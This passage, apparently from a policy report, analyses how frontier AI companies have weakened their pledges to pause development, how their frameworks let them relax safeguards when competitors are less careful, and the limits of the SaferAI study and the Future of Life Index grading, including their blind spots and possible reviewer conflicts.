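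Anthropic explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky, giving his own views, defended the rewrite partly by arguing that rigid commitments can distort judgements about risk. If a company must stop work whenever its testers find that a model has crossed a threshold, people there have a strong reason to avoid that finding. Anthropic's supporters could also say that a pause by one company does little good if less careful ones carry on.

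Both arguments have some merit, but they support different policies. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and dealt with distorted judgement by having someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The argument about competitors justifies dropping the pledge, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it adopted the policy.

There is no clear evidence that Anthropic broke the old promise, because it never publicly concluded that its safeguards were too weak for it to continue. It changed the promise before having to act on it. In the same month, it conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge as it was becoming more likely to apply, though this doesn't prove that the company was trying to escape an obligation.

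The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Freshfields' summary mentions no exception for competitors in the promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold. Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds, so it may define an intolerable risk by how much its model adds to the danger from other developers. That answer probably fits the wording of the commitments, but it removes most of the promise's force.

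One reviewer for the Index judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended reversing it. Yet Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, and its overall grade stayed at C+. Its score under the SaferAI method would also have changed little. The criterion on halting development is worth 3.25% of the total, so cutting Anthropic's score on it from 50% to zero would have lowered its total by about 1.6 points. That would probably have put OpenAI narrowly ahead, but the totals would not have shown that Anthropic had given up its best-known promise.

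The Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

### When a competitor is careless

Several frameworks let a company take more risk if its competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards under fairly strict conditions, and Anthropic's board and trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' behavior. Google DeepMind added a clause in version 3.0 that lets it weigh how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Meta built the comparison into its threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model can already do the same thing,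 Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold and Meta needs no exception.

The companies argue that a strict safeguard prevents little harm if a criminal can use another model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

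Critics worry about what happens when many companies have such clauses. Suppose three companies each block 99 out of 100 dangerous requests:

1. The first cuts costs, and its filter now blocks only 90.
2. The second has a clause like OpenAI's, which requires it to stay safer than the competitor, and relaxes to 93.
3. The third asks only how much risk it adds to what is already available. It decides that blocking 92 adds almost nothing.

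The second and third companies have followed their frameworks, yet dangerous requests now succeed seven to ten times as often as before. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI also requires itself to find that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. That requirement might have stopped the second company. But OpenAI makes the judgement itself, and each step looks small compared with the one before.

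An agreement that bound every company would remove much of the need for these clauses. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of them would stop only if several well-funded companies in the United States, China and elsewhere stopped at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify. None has offered to stop first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it was over.

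### What the grades miss

A grader can read a framework in an afternoon, but finding out whether staff followed it may take months inside the company. The SaferAI study therefore doesn't check compliance, and it warns that it may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little. It also scores whether a promise exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn full marks for hiring an outside auditor who knows nothing about AI. The Index looks further, but the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

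Vague promises create a different problem, because a company that says it "may" notify the police hasn't broken its promise if it doesn't. Stelling and colleagues deduct points for vague language, which gives companies a reason to make definite promises. But a company's lawyers are likely to care more about the fine California can impose for breaking a definite promise than about a lower score.

Companies that disclose more are easier to criticize. OpenAI was the only company in the Index to explain how outside testing related to its own staff's use of a model. It said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute then told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. The advice was sound, but other companies may have the same problem and have avoided criticism by saying nothing. Similarly, the public argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was possible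 only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a detailed safety report.

Companies don't earn good grades by staying silent, as Mistral and DeepSeek show, but their silence makes their behaviour harder to judge. For example, the Index's reviewers disagreed about companies with no published whistleblowing policy and no reported retaliation. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of complaints, which could mean either that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak.

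The graders also have their own views and interests. One of the Index's seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin is among OpenAI's most persistent critics. The institute averages the reviewers' grades, which limits any one person's influence, but it keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how much they differed. Two of the Index's indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, though a company could have good reasons to decline either. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a company can point to the line it disputes.
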